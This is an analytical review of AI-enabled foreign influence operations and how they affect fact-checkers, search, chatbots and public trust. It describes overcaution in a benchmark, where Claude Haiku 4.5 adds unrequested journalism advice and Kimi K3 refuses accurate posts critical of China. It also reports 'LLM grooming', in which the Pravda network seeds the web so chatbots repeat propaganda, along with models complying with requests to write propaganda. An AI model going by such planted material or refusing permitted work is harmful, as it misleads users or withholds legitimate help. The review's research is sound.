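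In both October cases, the operators got their widest distribution from people they had deceived. Such human help is slow and expensive to arrange, and AI had not replaced it. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) similarly concludes that AI strengthened Iran's influence work without fundamentally changing its strategy.

An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who used several companies' models, including a Russian group that used ChatGPT to write instructions for another company's video generator. Operators who seem to use AI only for paperwork may therefore be making their videos elsewhere. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, describes operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses. These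 progress reports are weak evidence of success, because the operatives have reason to exaggerate.

### Swarms

Many researchers expect the next change to come from AI agents, which are models that can plan, use accounts and tools, and act over long periods. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, that one operator could soon run thousands of distinct AI personas. Older networks of automated accounts were easy to detect because they repeated a script. Agents in a swarm would coordinate, hold conversations, join existing communities, keep testing which messages worked, and stay active for months or years.

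Most of the harms Schroeder and colleagues describe involve persuasion, above all a false impression that everybody agrees. But they also expect AI swarms to cause confusion and withdrawal. If people come to think that much of what they read is AI-generated, they may trust nobody online, accuse real users of being bots, and retreat into private groups. Schroeder and colleagues call this "epistemic vertigo" and suggest that some operators might welcome being exposed, because news of a swarm could spread as much doubt as the swarm itself.

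The article is a forecast and does not report a swarm in operation. Its main historical comparison is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the failure to human labour, blunt messages and slow learning, which they say AI would overcome. The concentrated audience also suggests a distribution problem, because ten times as many posts would not have helped if the same 1 percent had read them. A swarm would have to reach communities that the 2016 accounts never reached, and the most important thing to find out is whether it can.

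Several of the same researchers have built a simulator to study such campaigns. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places up to 100,000 AI agents on an imitation social network. Most play ordinary civilians, some play operators, and a manager gives the operators private guidance. Each civilian has numbers that represent attitudes, such as trust in a source. When a civilian sees a post, a language model assesses it and a fixed rule determines whether those numbers change. The researchers run the simulation with and without the operators and measure the campaign's effect as the difference in results.

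The simulator keeps a full record of who saw what, which real platforms rarely share, so it could help test detection methods. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how much a swarm would influence real people. The rule for how attitudes change is an assumption, and a rule that let them change more easily would make the swarm more powerful. The simulator also measures movement towards a chosen target. This suits persuasion and could capture falling trust in a newspaper, but a campaign that left people believing several different versions of an event might barely register.

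There is little evidence from real campaigns. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (August 2025) reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The company claimed it could profile users and tailor messages to them at scale. Three months later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy wrote that they had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. The hundreds of accounts that Anthropic found come closer to one, but older networks could also make many accounts promote one view for a week. A swarm would have to adapt to replies and results without waiting for human instructions.

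### How often models comply

Operators need a model that will write the posts they ask for. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 17 models will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets and accounts. The researchers collect the claims each week and choose potentially harmful ones that a fact-check has not found to be true. Another model judges the answers, counting an answer as compliant if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. The table shows eight of the models tested in July 2026, with a control in which the researchers asked for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

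| Model | Complied | Wrote any post | Complied for harmless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 56% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 53% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 67% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 85% | 91% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 100% | 96% |

A model can fail to comply with a request without refusing it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post almost every time, but in 35 percent of cases it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful. Ministral 14B made the claim worse in 62 percent of its answers, for example by inventing details. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones from the same company.

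Caution has a downside, since Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed the control by adding unrequested advice about journalism. A low compliance rate can also reflect censorship. Kimi K3 complied with only 24 percent of requests for accurate posts critical of China, such as one about the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests.

The most permissive model matters more than the average across models, because an operator can switch to it. Anyone can download some of these models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and run them where no company can see the requests or close the account. An operator refused by a stricter model may still have to settle for lower-quality output. The benchmark tested requests only in English and did not measure whether the posts would influence anyone. It also tested whether the answer kept one particular claim, so it is a better guide to persuasion than to confusion.

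### Slopaganda

"Slop" is a common name for low-quality AI material produced in bulk. "Slopaganda" is slop spread for political ends. The philosophers Michał Klincewicz, Mark Alfano and Amir Ebrahimi Fard introduced the word in 2025. Much slopaganda is openly artificial, and its makers often seem not to care whether viewers think it is real.

Governments now publish such material under their own names. Quelle and colleagues describe how, during the conflict with the United States and Israel, Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and videos that exaggerated Iran's military power. Iranian diplomats also posted memes about the war. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of an arrested protester, the lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to make her appear to be crying. When people objected, a White House spokesman replied that the memes would continue.

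These examples differ in how much their effect depends on being believed. An exaggerated missile strike impresses people most if they believe it, so it is closer to persuasion, or to the deterrence on Komov's list. A meme can mock an enemy and please supporters without anyone believing it. The altered photograph was realistic enough to mislead, and the reply treated it as a joke only after people had noticed the alteration. If officials regularly mix real pictures with altered ones, viewers may reasonably trust the real ones less. "Slopaganda" therefore describes a kind of material that may be made to persuade, entertain, frighten or confuse.

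### Whether low engagement means failure

Graphika and the EEAS treat low engagement, meaning few likes, comments and shares from real users, as a sign that AI-enabled operations have had little impact. This is reasonable for operations meant to persuade, since people convinced by a post sometimes share it. Platforms also tend to show people less of what others ignore.

Engagement is a poorer measure of confusion than of persuasion. Someone who reads three incompatible accounts of an event and gives up on working out what happened has no reason to share any of them. Videos can also get many views but few reactions. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, had more than 4,500 videos and 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe it as failing to attract real engagement. The network confused almost nobody if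 most of those views came from bots, but if most came from people, a lack of comments is little evidence of what they took away.

This defence of the operations can let operators avoid ever admitting failure, because they could call any ignored post a success at confusing people. Material that nobody sees cannot confuse anyone directly, so low reach is much better evidence of failure than low engagement. According to DiResta, AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but their influence on public opinion remains in question.

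Platforms could settle much of the disagreement by hiding an operation's posts from a random group of users, as in the experiment suggested for the war videos. Here they would survey users about events on which the evidence is clear, asking what happened, how sure they are, and whether they think they could find out. They could also offer a link to good evidence and record who opened it. Platforms know which real users scrolled past a post without reacting. If those users were less sure of the truth, or less willing to check, than similar users from whom the posts were hidden, engagement would be the wrong measure. If a large study found no difference, the critics who interpret low engagement as failure would be right about direct exposure.

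Such an experiment would miss indirect effects, because they would reach both groups of users alike. People who never see the posts may still hear on the news that fakes are everywhere, or ask a chatbot that has picked up the material.

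## Attacks on fact-checkers, search and chatbots

People who come across a doubtful claim usually look for a fact-check, search the web or ask a chatbot rather than investigate it from scratch. Because they use these tools for every subject, an operation that makes one of them slow or unreliable can spread doubt to subjects the operation never mentions. In the earlier model, this lowers *q*, people's estimate of the chance that checking would settle a question, for many questions at once.

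An operator can undermine fact-checking just by delaying it. Suppose a fact-checking desk receives ten rumours a week and has time to check all ten. If the operator sends ten more that look equally urgent and the desk can't tell them apart, it will leave about half of the original rumours unchecked, possibly including one about a polluted reservoir in which the operator has no interest. A desk that recognizes the operator's rumours on sight loses almost no checking time.

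### Operation Overload

Since at least August 2023, a pro-Russian operation has been sending fabricated stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers with requests to verify them. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Finnish company CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech, gave the operation its name. Other researchers call it Matryoshka or Storm-1679.

The operators posted each story on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on websites friendly to the Kremlin. Accounts on X pointed journalists to it, and people posing as concerned citizens emailed links to newsrooms. The same story might arrive as a video, a screenshot of an article and a photograph of graffiti, which made it seem to be spreading on its own. The emails came from Monday to Friday, which suggests that sending them was someone's office job.

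Many of the videos carried the stolen logo of a real broadcaster. One, in the style of Al Jazeera, claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had burned down a DNA testing centre after learning that he was only 8 percent Ukrainian. Another claimed that a France 24 fact-checker had paid an artist to paint graffiti against Zelenskyy so that her team could blame Russia. Anyone who believed that story would have reason to distrust her other work.

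For the first report, the researchers collected 221 emails from 20 organizations and more than 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024. Accounts on X had approached over 800 organizations. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the third report in the series, counts more than 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes between September 2024 and the middle of 2025. The number of fakes rose from about 28 to about 60 a month, though better collection may explain some of the increase. The new material was often AI-generated or deceptively edited. It imitated more than 180 people and institutions, sometimes with faked voices, and had spread to Bluesky and TikTok.

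The operation was still active in 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) documents 141 videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August. They falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, fraud, addiction and other things. The politicians came from five parties, not including the far-right AfD, so the videos also look like ordinary persuasion on the AfD's behalf.

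Meyer reports that researchers in the United States and Sweden link Overload to the Social Design Agency (SDA), the contractor behind Doppelganger. Their evidence is circumstantial. The two campaigns share tactics and distribution networks, and a Telegram channel that spread Overload's fakes appears in a leaked presentation from an organization mentioned in SDA's papers.

### Wasting checkers' time or gaining publicity

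Operators who send fakes to fact-checkers may want to keep them too busy for more important work, or may want the fact-checkers' articles to spread the story to readers who would otherwise never have seen it.

Overload took up fact-checkers' time. For a sample of about 50 fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and established media, many of which repeated one another's work. They thought the full collection would produce two or three times as many. At four hours per article, 750 articles would take 3,000 hours, less than two years' work for one person. That is a small loss when spread across the world's fact-checkers, but a serious one for a three-person outlet that receives every email. The estimate excludes time spent on fakes that nobody wrote about, and nobody has counted the other rumours that went unchecked as a result.

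The best evidence for the publicity motive is an email exchange from February 2024. A journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the requests with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted it and asked whether as many people as possible could see the outlet's work. Atanasova and colleagues treat this as proof that the operators wanted coverage, even from a debunk, but it falls short of proof because someone pretending to be a worried citizen would ask the same thing.

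The content of the fakes also suggests that the aim was publicity. The DNA story is quick to disprove and makes an entertaining article, whereas a dull, plausible claim about a procurement contract would waste more of a fact-checker's time. However, Atanasova and colleagues saw the plots grow more complicated over time, with more impersonated people to contact, which would fit an attempt to waste fact-checkers' time. A single debunk can serve both aims, and if SDA is involved it can serve a third, since that company collected hostile press coverage as a sign of its effectiveness.

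The operation seems to have made little progress toward either aim by 2025. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checkers in Southeast Europe had learned to recognize the emails, which affected their work significantly less than before. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors such campaigns, found in *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) that X had removed 73 percent of the sampled posts on its platform, up from 20 percent the previous quarter, and that TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90 percent. The remaining posts had little engagement from real users, and some TikTok posts had more likes than views, a sign of bots.

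ISD concluded that researchers and journalists should keep monitoring the operation but report on it only if it attracted real users, changed tactics, or left patterns that could help platforms detect it. CheckFirst asks journalists not to report isolated fakes without describing the campaign behind them. This advice is hard to follow during an election, when a candidate accused of murder in a video has good reason to want a correction. In the summer of 2026, German media covered the videos in detail and the domestic intelligence service issued a warning, which gave the operators publicity they may have wanted.

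### The Pravda network

While Overload sends its fakes to human fact-checkers, another Russian effort, the Pravda network, fills the web with pages that search engines and chatbots may pick up. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the network, which is unrelated to the old Communist Party newspaper, as about 150 websites in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

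The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and its accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The nonprofit therefore suggested that the network was aimed at chatbots instead of people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and called the tactic "LLM grooming". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.)

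John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's stories, but that doesn't mean he knows what its owners plan. Its lack of readers is also ambiguous evidence of their plans, because copying articles automatically costs very little and a company paid to publish may not mind that nobody visits.

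Some of the Pravda network's pages have reached tools people use to check facts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them in Wikipedia articles, in the Community Notes that X users write to correct posts, and in chatbot answers.

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answer through the text used to train the model, perhaps collected a year earlier, or through a web search the chatbot runs when somebody asks a question. A company can block a known website from search results the same day, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned. A link to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot found it by searching, but is little evidence of whether the model was also trained on it.

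### Two audits with different answers

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, October 2025) put the figure at 5 percent, based on a test in April 2025.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
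| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 questions, each asked 8 times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 34% | 5% |
| Answers with a link to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers worded their prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral, a third were worded as if the claim were true, and in a third the researcher posed as a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and told the chatbots to begin with "yes" or "no". NewsGuard did not publish separate results for its three styles. If the chatbots had failed on 5 percent of the neutral prompts, 15 percent of the leading ones and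 80 percent of the malign ones, the average would still be 33 percent.

Wording can't explain the whole difference, though, because both teams asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the claim as fact, a far higher rate than the 5 percent that Alyukov and colleagues found overall. The six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested may have been worse than the others. The web had also changed by the time Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, partly because NewsGuard's report had debunked this claim and others they asked about.

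Alyukov and colleagues asked each of four chatbots the same 13 questions eight times to allow for randomness, but three of the chatbots gave nearly the same answers every time. The 416 answers are therefore closer to 52 separate results, and a different choice of questions could have changed the 5 percent figure considerably.

### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, never produced a Pravda link. All 34 links came in answers to narrow questions, for example about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. If the network had shaped the models more generally, they reason, links should have appeared for the broad questions too.

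This explains the links well but not the false answers. Only 4 of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. Those errors may have come from other websites, training or the model's own invention, and it isn't possible to tell which from the study.

Data voids and deliberate seeding can also easily occur together. An invented event creates its own void because no reliable outlet has covered it. Lawfare describes how a story that has spread through fringe sites can dominate the search results for its particular names and phrases. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit voids on purpose, but point out that Pravda copies everything, including stories that Western media have covered heavily. That is a fair point about intent, but a network that copies everything will still fill some voids by accident.

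In the Harvard study, 30 answers linked to Pravda without supporting a false claim, and a third of these presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports". This finding matters more for confusion than the study's headline figure. An audit for repeated falsehoods counts such an answer as a success, but a reader may come away thinking that nobody knows whether the laboratories exist. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot, which included them in about 27 percent of its answers.

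### Audits since then

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Part of the rise came from chatbots answering more questions. They declined 31 percent of questions in 2024 and none in 2025, according to NewsGuard, as quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the questions they did answer in 2024, the rate of false claims was already 26 percent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the rate for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, was a little over 28 percent.

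In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots and compared them with ordinary search. They chose 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and asked each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about each story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Muddled answers counted as failures.

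NPR counted only complete failures when it compared chatbots with search engines. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and the three products varied widely. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most of the stories for which they appeared. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates.

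Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That is probably true, so the results describe what happens when people ask about a piece of propaganda, not how often they encounter it. The test is still more useful for judging ordinary users' risk than one that includes malign prompts, because someone checking whether a story is true won't ask a chatbot to help spread it.

Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If so, a debunk can be worth writing even if few people read it, which weakens the case for ignoring Operation Overload.

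### Grok and the Netanyahu videos

Chatbots also make serious errors about genuine material even when no one is attacking them. One example followed rumours in March 2026 that Netanyahu had died and that Israel was using an AI double. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that one post about Netanyahu's apparent sixth finger drew nearly five million views. After Netanyahu posted a café video in reply, users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether it was real.

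IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* quotes a 15 March reply in which Grok called a real video of Netanyahu in a café a deepfake. Journalists matched the interior to a café near Jerusalem, which had posted its own photographs of the visit. Two days after that reply, Grok described another real video, of Netanyahu with the American ambassador Mike Huckabee, as satirical AI content. NDTV's *Sorry. You Blew It* reports that Huckabee publicly corrected the chatbot.

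In its first reply, Grok gave as a reason that "the original post" had called the video advanced, unreleased AI, so it apparently treated a user's description as evidence. Its second reply referred to the rumours of Netanyahu's death. A chatbot can thus base its answer on a rumour, and people then cite the answer to support the rumour. Factnameh, in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*, found that users often took Grok's wrong answers as confirmation. In the cases Factnameh reviewed, Grok also gave wrong places and dates for footage, and different answers in Persian and English.

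Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly gives it more chances to answer wrongly. In June 2025 an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views on X, and the person who posted it challenged others to check it with Grok. Grok contradicted the poster, but users then tagged it 353 times and received 312 replies, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Even a chatbot that was right nine times in ten would have produced about 31 wrong replies, so anyone who wanted a wrong answer could have found one. People who saw both right and wrong answers could reasonably conclude that asking was pointless.

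### Whether asking a chatbot helps

There is little good evidence on how often people check news with chatbots. In a 2025 survey across 48 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 7 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, and 15 percent of those under 25. These figures include people who only wanted a summary, and use has probably grown since. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes chatbots as competing with search engines for finding news. The count of questions to Grok shows that some people use it to check viral videos, but not what share of viewers do. AI companies could publish totals, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

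Accurate chatbot answers also don't necessarily help people judge what is true. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested this with 2,159 people in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). ChatGPT correctly identified about 90 percent of the false headlines, but seeing its judgements did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas seeing fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. The experiment used an early model without web search, so current chatbots might well help more.

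The finding about unsure answers still looks relevant. When NPR asked Meta AI about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it warn that no official source confirmed the story. Links don't fully protect readers either. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries weren't supported by the cited pages.

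Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, nevertheless told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his own field. He recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. He has also seen chatbots find the only existing debunk of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and explain it in English. But drawing on sources in other languages can also introduce propaganda. A study in *Nature* found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and found similar patterns for other countries with little press freedom. NPR's test was in English, so its results may be too optimistic for people who ask in those countries' languages.

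## Whether exposure makes people give up on the truth

People who catch a chatbot in a mistake may conclude that nobody can find out what is true, or they may turn to a newspaper instead. An operation that aims at epistemic helplessness needs the first reaction. The argument that exposure to fakes produces this reaction has several steps, and it fails if any one of them is wrong.

| What has to happen | How it could fail |
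|---|---|
| People meet the false material, or hear about it | Most people see very little of it |
| They conclude that they cannot tell true from false | They stay confident, rightly or wrongly |
| Their doubt spreads to reliable sources | They distrust only the places where they expect fakes |
| They stop looking for information or acting on it | They look harder, or turn to a source they already trust |

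People who lose confidence in their own ability to judge a video don't necessarily give up on the truth. They can still learn what happened from somebody they trust, so their faith in checking (*q* in the earlier model) need not fall much. Most studies test only one or two of the steps from exposure to giving up, and none seems to have followed the same people through the whole process in a real campaign.

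### How much of a real campaign people see

The best evidence on exposure concerns the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American users before and during the election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds over eight months.

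But exposure was concentrated in a small group. About 15 respondents, or 1 percent, received 70 percent of the content, and 10 percent of respondents received 98 percent of it. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about 4 of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent received none. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents did, mostly because ordinary accounts they followed had retweeted the posts.

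Eady and colleagues then compared exposure with changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, and how they voted. They found no meaningful relationship. For all but one of the 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarization, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The voting measure that comes closest to demoralization counted Clinton supporters who switched to Trump, chose a third party or stayed at home. Its relationship with exposure was also near zero.

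These outcomes suit a study of persuasion, but Eady and colleagues did not examine how sure people were of anything, whether they thought they could tell true from false, how much they trusted the news, or how much of it they followed. A voter can favour a border wall as much as before and be less certain about every fact in the debate. The result is good evidence against large persuasive effects but little evidence about confusion. The study was also observational and covered only posts on Twitter, and the concentration of exposure would have made any effect on doubt hard to see. If the campaign had left only those 15 people helpless, the sample average would hardly have changed.

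People can also hear about a campaign without seeing any of it. Eady and colleagues warn that foreign campaigns may succeed through the domestic reaction they provoke, and that the study's results do not rule out damage to Americans' faith in their elections. *Echoes of Doubt*, an article on generative AI and political disinformation, notes that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is fairly high. News about fakes may therefore reach far more people than the fakes do. This makes experiments on warnings more relevant to the helplessness argument than they might seem.

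### Confidence in telling real from fake

People seem to lose confidence when shown how good fakes have become. In Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou's *After Deception* (2025), 951 people in Germany saw or heard a real or fake item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and some then learned that it was a deepfake. Those people found media in general less credible afterwards, while people who had received a real item did not. The experiment also affected people's confidence in telling real from fake, even among those who had seen or heard only authentic material.

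Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and found that the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people detected them. Exposure to many fakes may therefore lower people's confidence in their own judgement without making that judgement much worse.

Outside experiments, exposure to fakes poorly predicts who has trouble telling what is true. *Signal, Noise, and Burnout* (Lee, 2025) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 9,360 Americans from September 2024, two months before a presidential election. People who relied on social media for news reported no more difficulty telling what was true than people who relied on mainstream outlets. Difficulty was associated with age, education and news fatigue. If seeing more fakes caused the difficulty, one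 would expect social media users to report more of it, because social media have no editors to keep fakes out. But the survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show whether fatigue makes the truth seem hard to find or searching for the truth causes fatigue.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The most informative test of what people do with their doubts is a field experiment with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected German daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) reported it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, and Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results under the same title in July. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, had the idea for the experiment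 while reading about deepfakes before the 2024 American election. He reasoned that trustworthiness should become more valuable as it becomes scarce.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked, for each pair, whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither was AI-generated. The control quiz used similar pictures, all of them real, and asked which country each was taken in. Afterwards readers answered questions about misinformation and trust. For about 6,000 of them, the researchers could also track visits to SZ's pages and subscription cancellations.

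| Outcome | Control quiz | AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88% | 28% |
| Perceived difficulty, from 0 to 6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Concern about misinformation | – | 0.31 SD higher |
| Trust in SZ | – | 0.06 SD lower |
| Average trust across six outlets and platforms | – | 0.09 SD lower |
| Daily visits to SZ in the first three days | – | 2.5% higher |
| Subscribers remaining after five months | – | 1.1 percentage points higher |

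Someone guessing at random among the four answers would have got 25 percent of the AI quiz right, so these readers did hardly better than chance and had good reason to doubt their own judgment afterwards.

The 2025 abstract reports a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations and the 2026 slides report 0.05, but the figures describe different measures. Trust in individual outlets (SZ, public television, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok) fell by 0.04 to 0.07. An index that averages each reader's answers about all six fell by 0.09, which rounds to 0.1. Averaging cancels out many of a reader's particular likes and dislikes, so readers differ less on the index than on any one outlet, and a drop of similar size in points is a larger fraction of a standard deviation.

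The drop in trust was small by either measure. Readers who took the control quiz rated their trust in SZ at 2.91 out of 3 on average, and the AI quiz lowered this by 0.019, as if one reader in fifty had reduced their score by a point. Concern rose much more in standard deviations, but it also started near the maximum, going from about 5.5 to 5.7 out of 6.

Doubt therefore spread to a reliable source, as the helplessness argument requires, but readers used that source slightly more. On average, each reader made about one extra visit every nine days. Readers went to SZ's pages directly and did not seek out more articles about AI, so they were probably not just following up the subject of the quiz. The increase shrank steadily and was no longer significant after the fifth day.

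The effect on subscriptions lasted longer than the effect on visits, but it depends on few people. After five months, about 4 percent of the control group had cancelled, compared with about 3 percent of those who took the AI quiz. Among the roughly 3,000 subscribers in the AI quiz group, that is a difference of fewer than 40 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The gap kept growing between the second and fifth months, long after the extra visits had faded, which is odd if worry about fakes kept people subscribed. A brief increase in reading might have renewed a habit, or the later growth might be chance.

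Campante and colleagues found the same increase in visits when they left out visits to SZ's surveys, which suggests that the AI quiz did not raise visits simply by being more fun. Readers who found the control quiz hard also behaved no differently from those who found it easy, which suggests that difficulty alone does not drive people to a newspaper. However, few readers found that quiz hard.

The alarm may not last. In February 2026 the researchers looked for longer-run effects in a different sample of 1,683 people and found no significant difference in concern about misinformation between the treatment and control groups (−0.02 standard deviations, *p* = 0.77). They also found no significant difference in trust in any outlet. The survey was large enough to rule out a lasting rise in concern of 0.31 standard deviations, but not a much smaller one. It could hardly have detected a loss of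 trust in SZ, because nearly everybody gave the newspaper the top score.

A second trial with SZ ended in October 2025. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), first listed a planned sample of about 100,000 subscribers and later about 150,000. One group received an emailed link to an article and quiz on recognizing deepfake videos, another received a link to an ordinary news story, and a third received no email. The July 2026 slides give no results from this trial. Its listed outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so even a clear result would not show whether readers' trust changed.

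### How a newspaper can lose trust and gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and value an outlet less the noisier its reports are. Generative AI adds the same amount of noise to every outlet's source material, but a trustworthy outlet can filter out some of it. The trustworthy outlet's reports still get worse, and trust in them falls. Because other outlets' reports get worse by more, demand for the trustworthy outlet can rise.

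The reader from the discussion of flooding starts with an uncertainty of 1, and a source's value is the share of that uncertainty it removes. Suppose Δ is 4 and a newspaper lets a tenth of Δ through.

| Source | Noise before | Value before | Noise after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Social media feed | 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.17 |

Suppose the feed is free and the newspaper costs a reader 0.4 on the same scale, in money and effort. Before the change, the feed is the better choice because the newspaper is worth only 0.4 after subtracting its cost. Afterwards, the newspaper is worth 0.21 after subtracting its cost and the feed is worth 0.17, so the reader switches to the newspaper while trusting both less than before. The reader switches only if the newspaper filters well. If it let half the new noise through, its value before subtracting the cost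 would drop to 0.31, which is less than the cost.

With the same numbers, a different reader could give up on the news. This reader never uses the feed and finds the news so tiring that the effort of reading the newspaper equals 0.7. Reading it was worthwhile when its value was 0.80 but isn't at 0.61, so this reader stops following the news altogether. The newspaper has become more valuable compared with the feed but less valuable compared with doing something else. Whether fakes drive people towards good sources or away from news therefore depends on how much effort following the news already takes, and people who subscribe to a serious newspaper and visit it several times a day evidently don't find it much of a burden.

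### Loyal readers and a friendly warning

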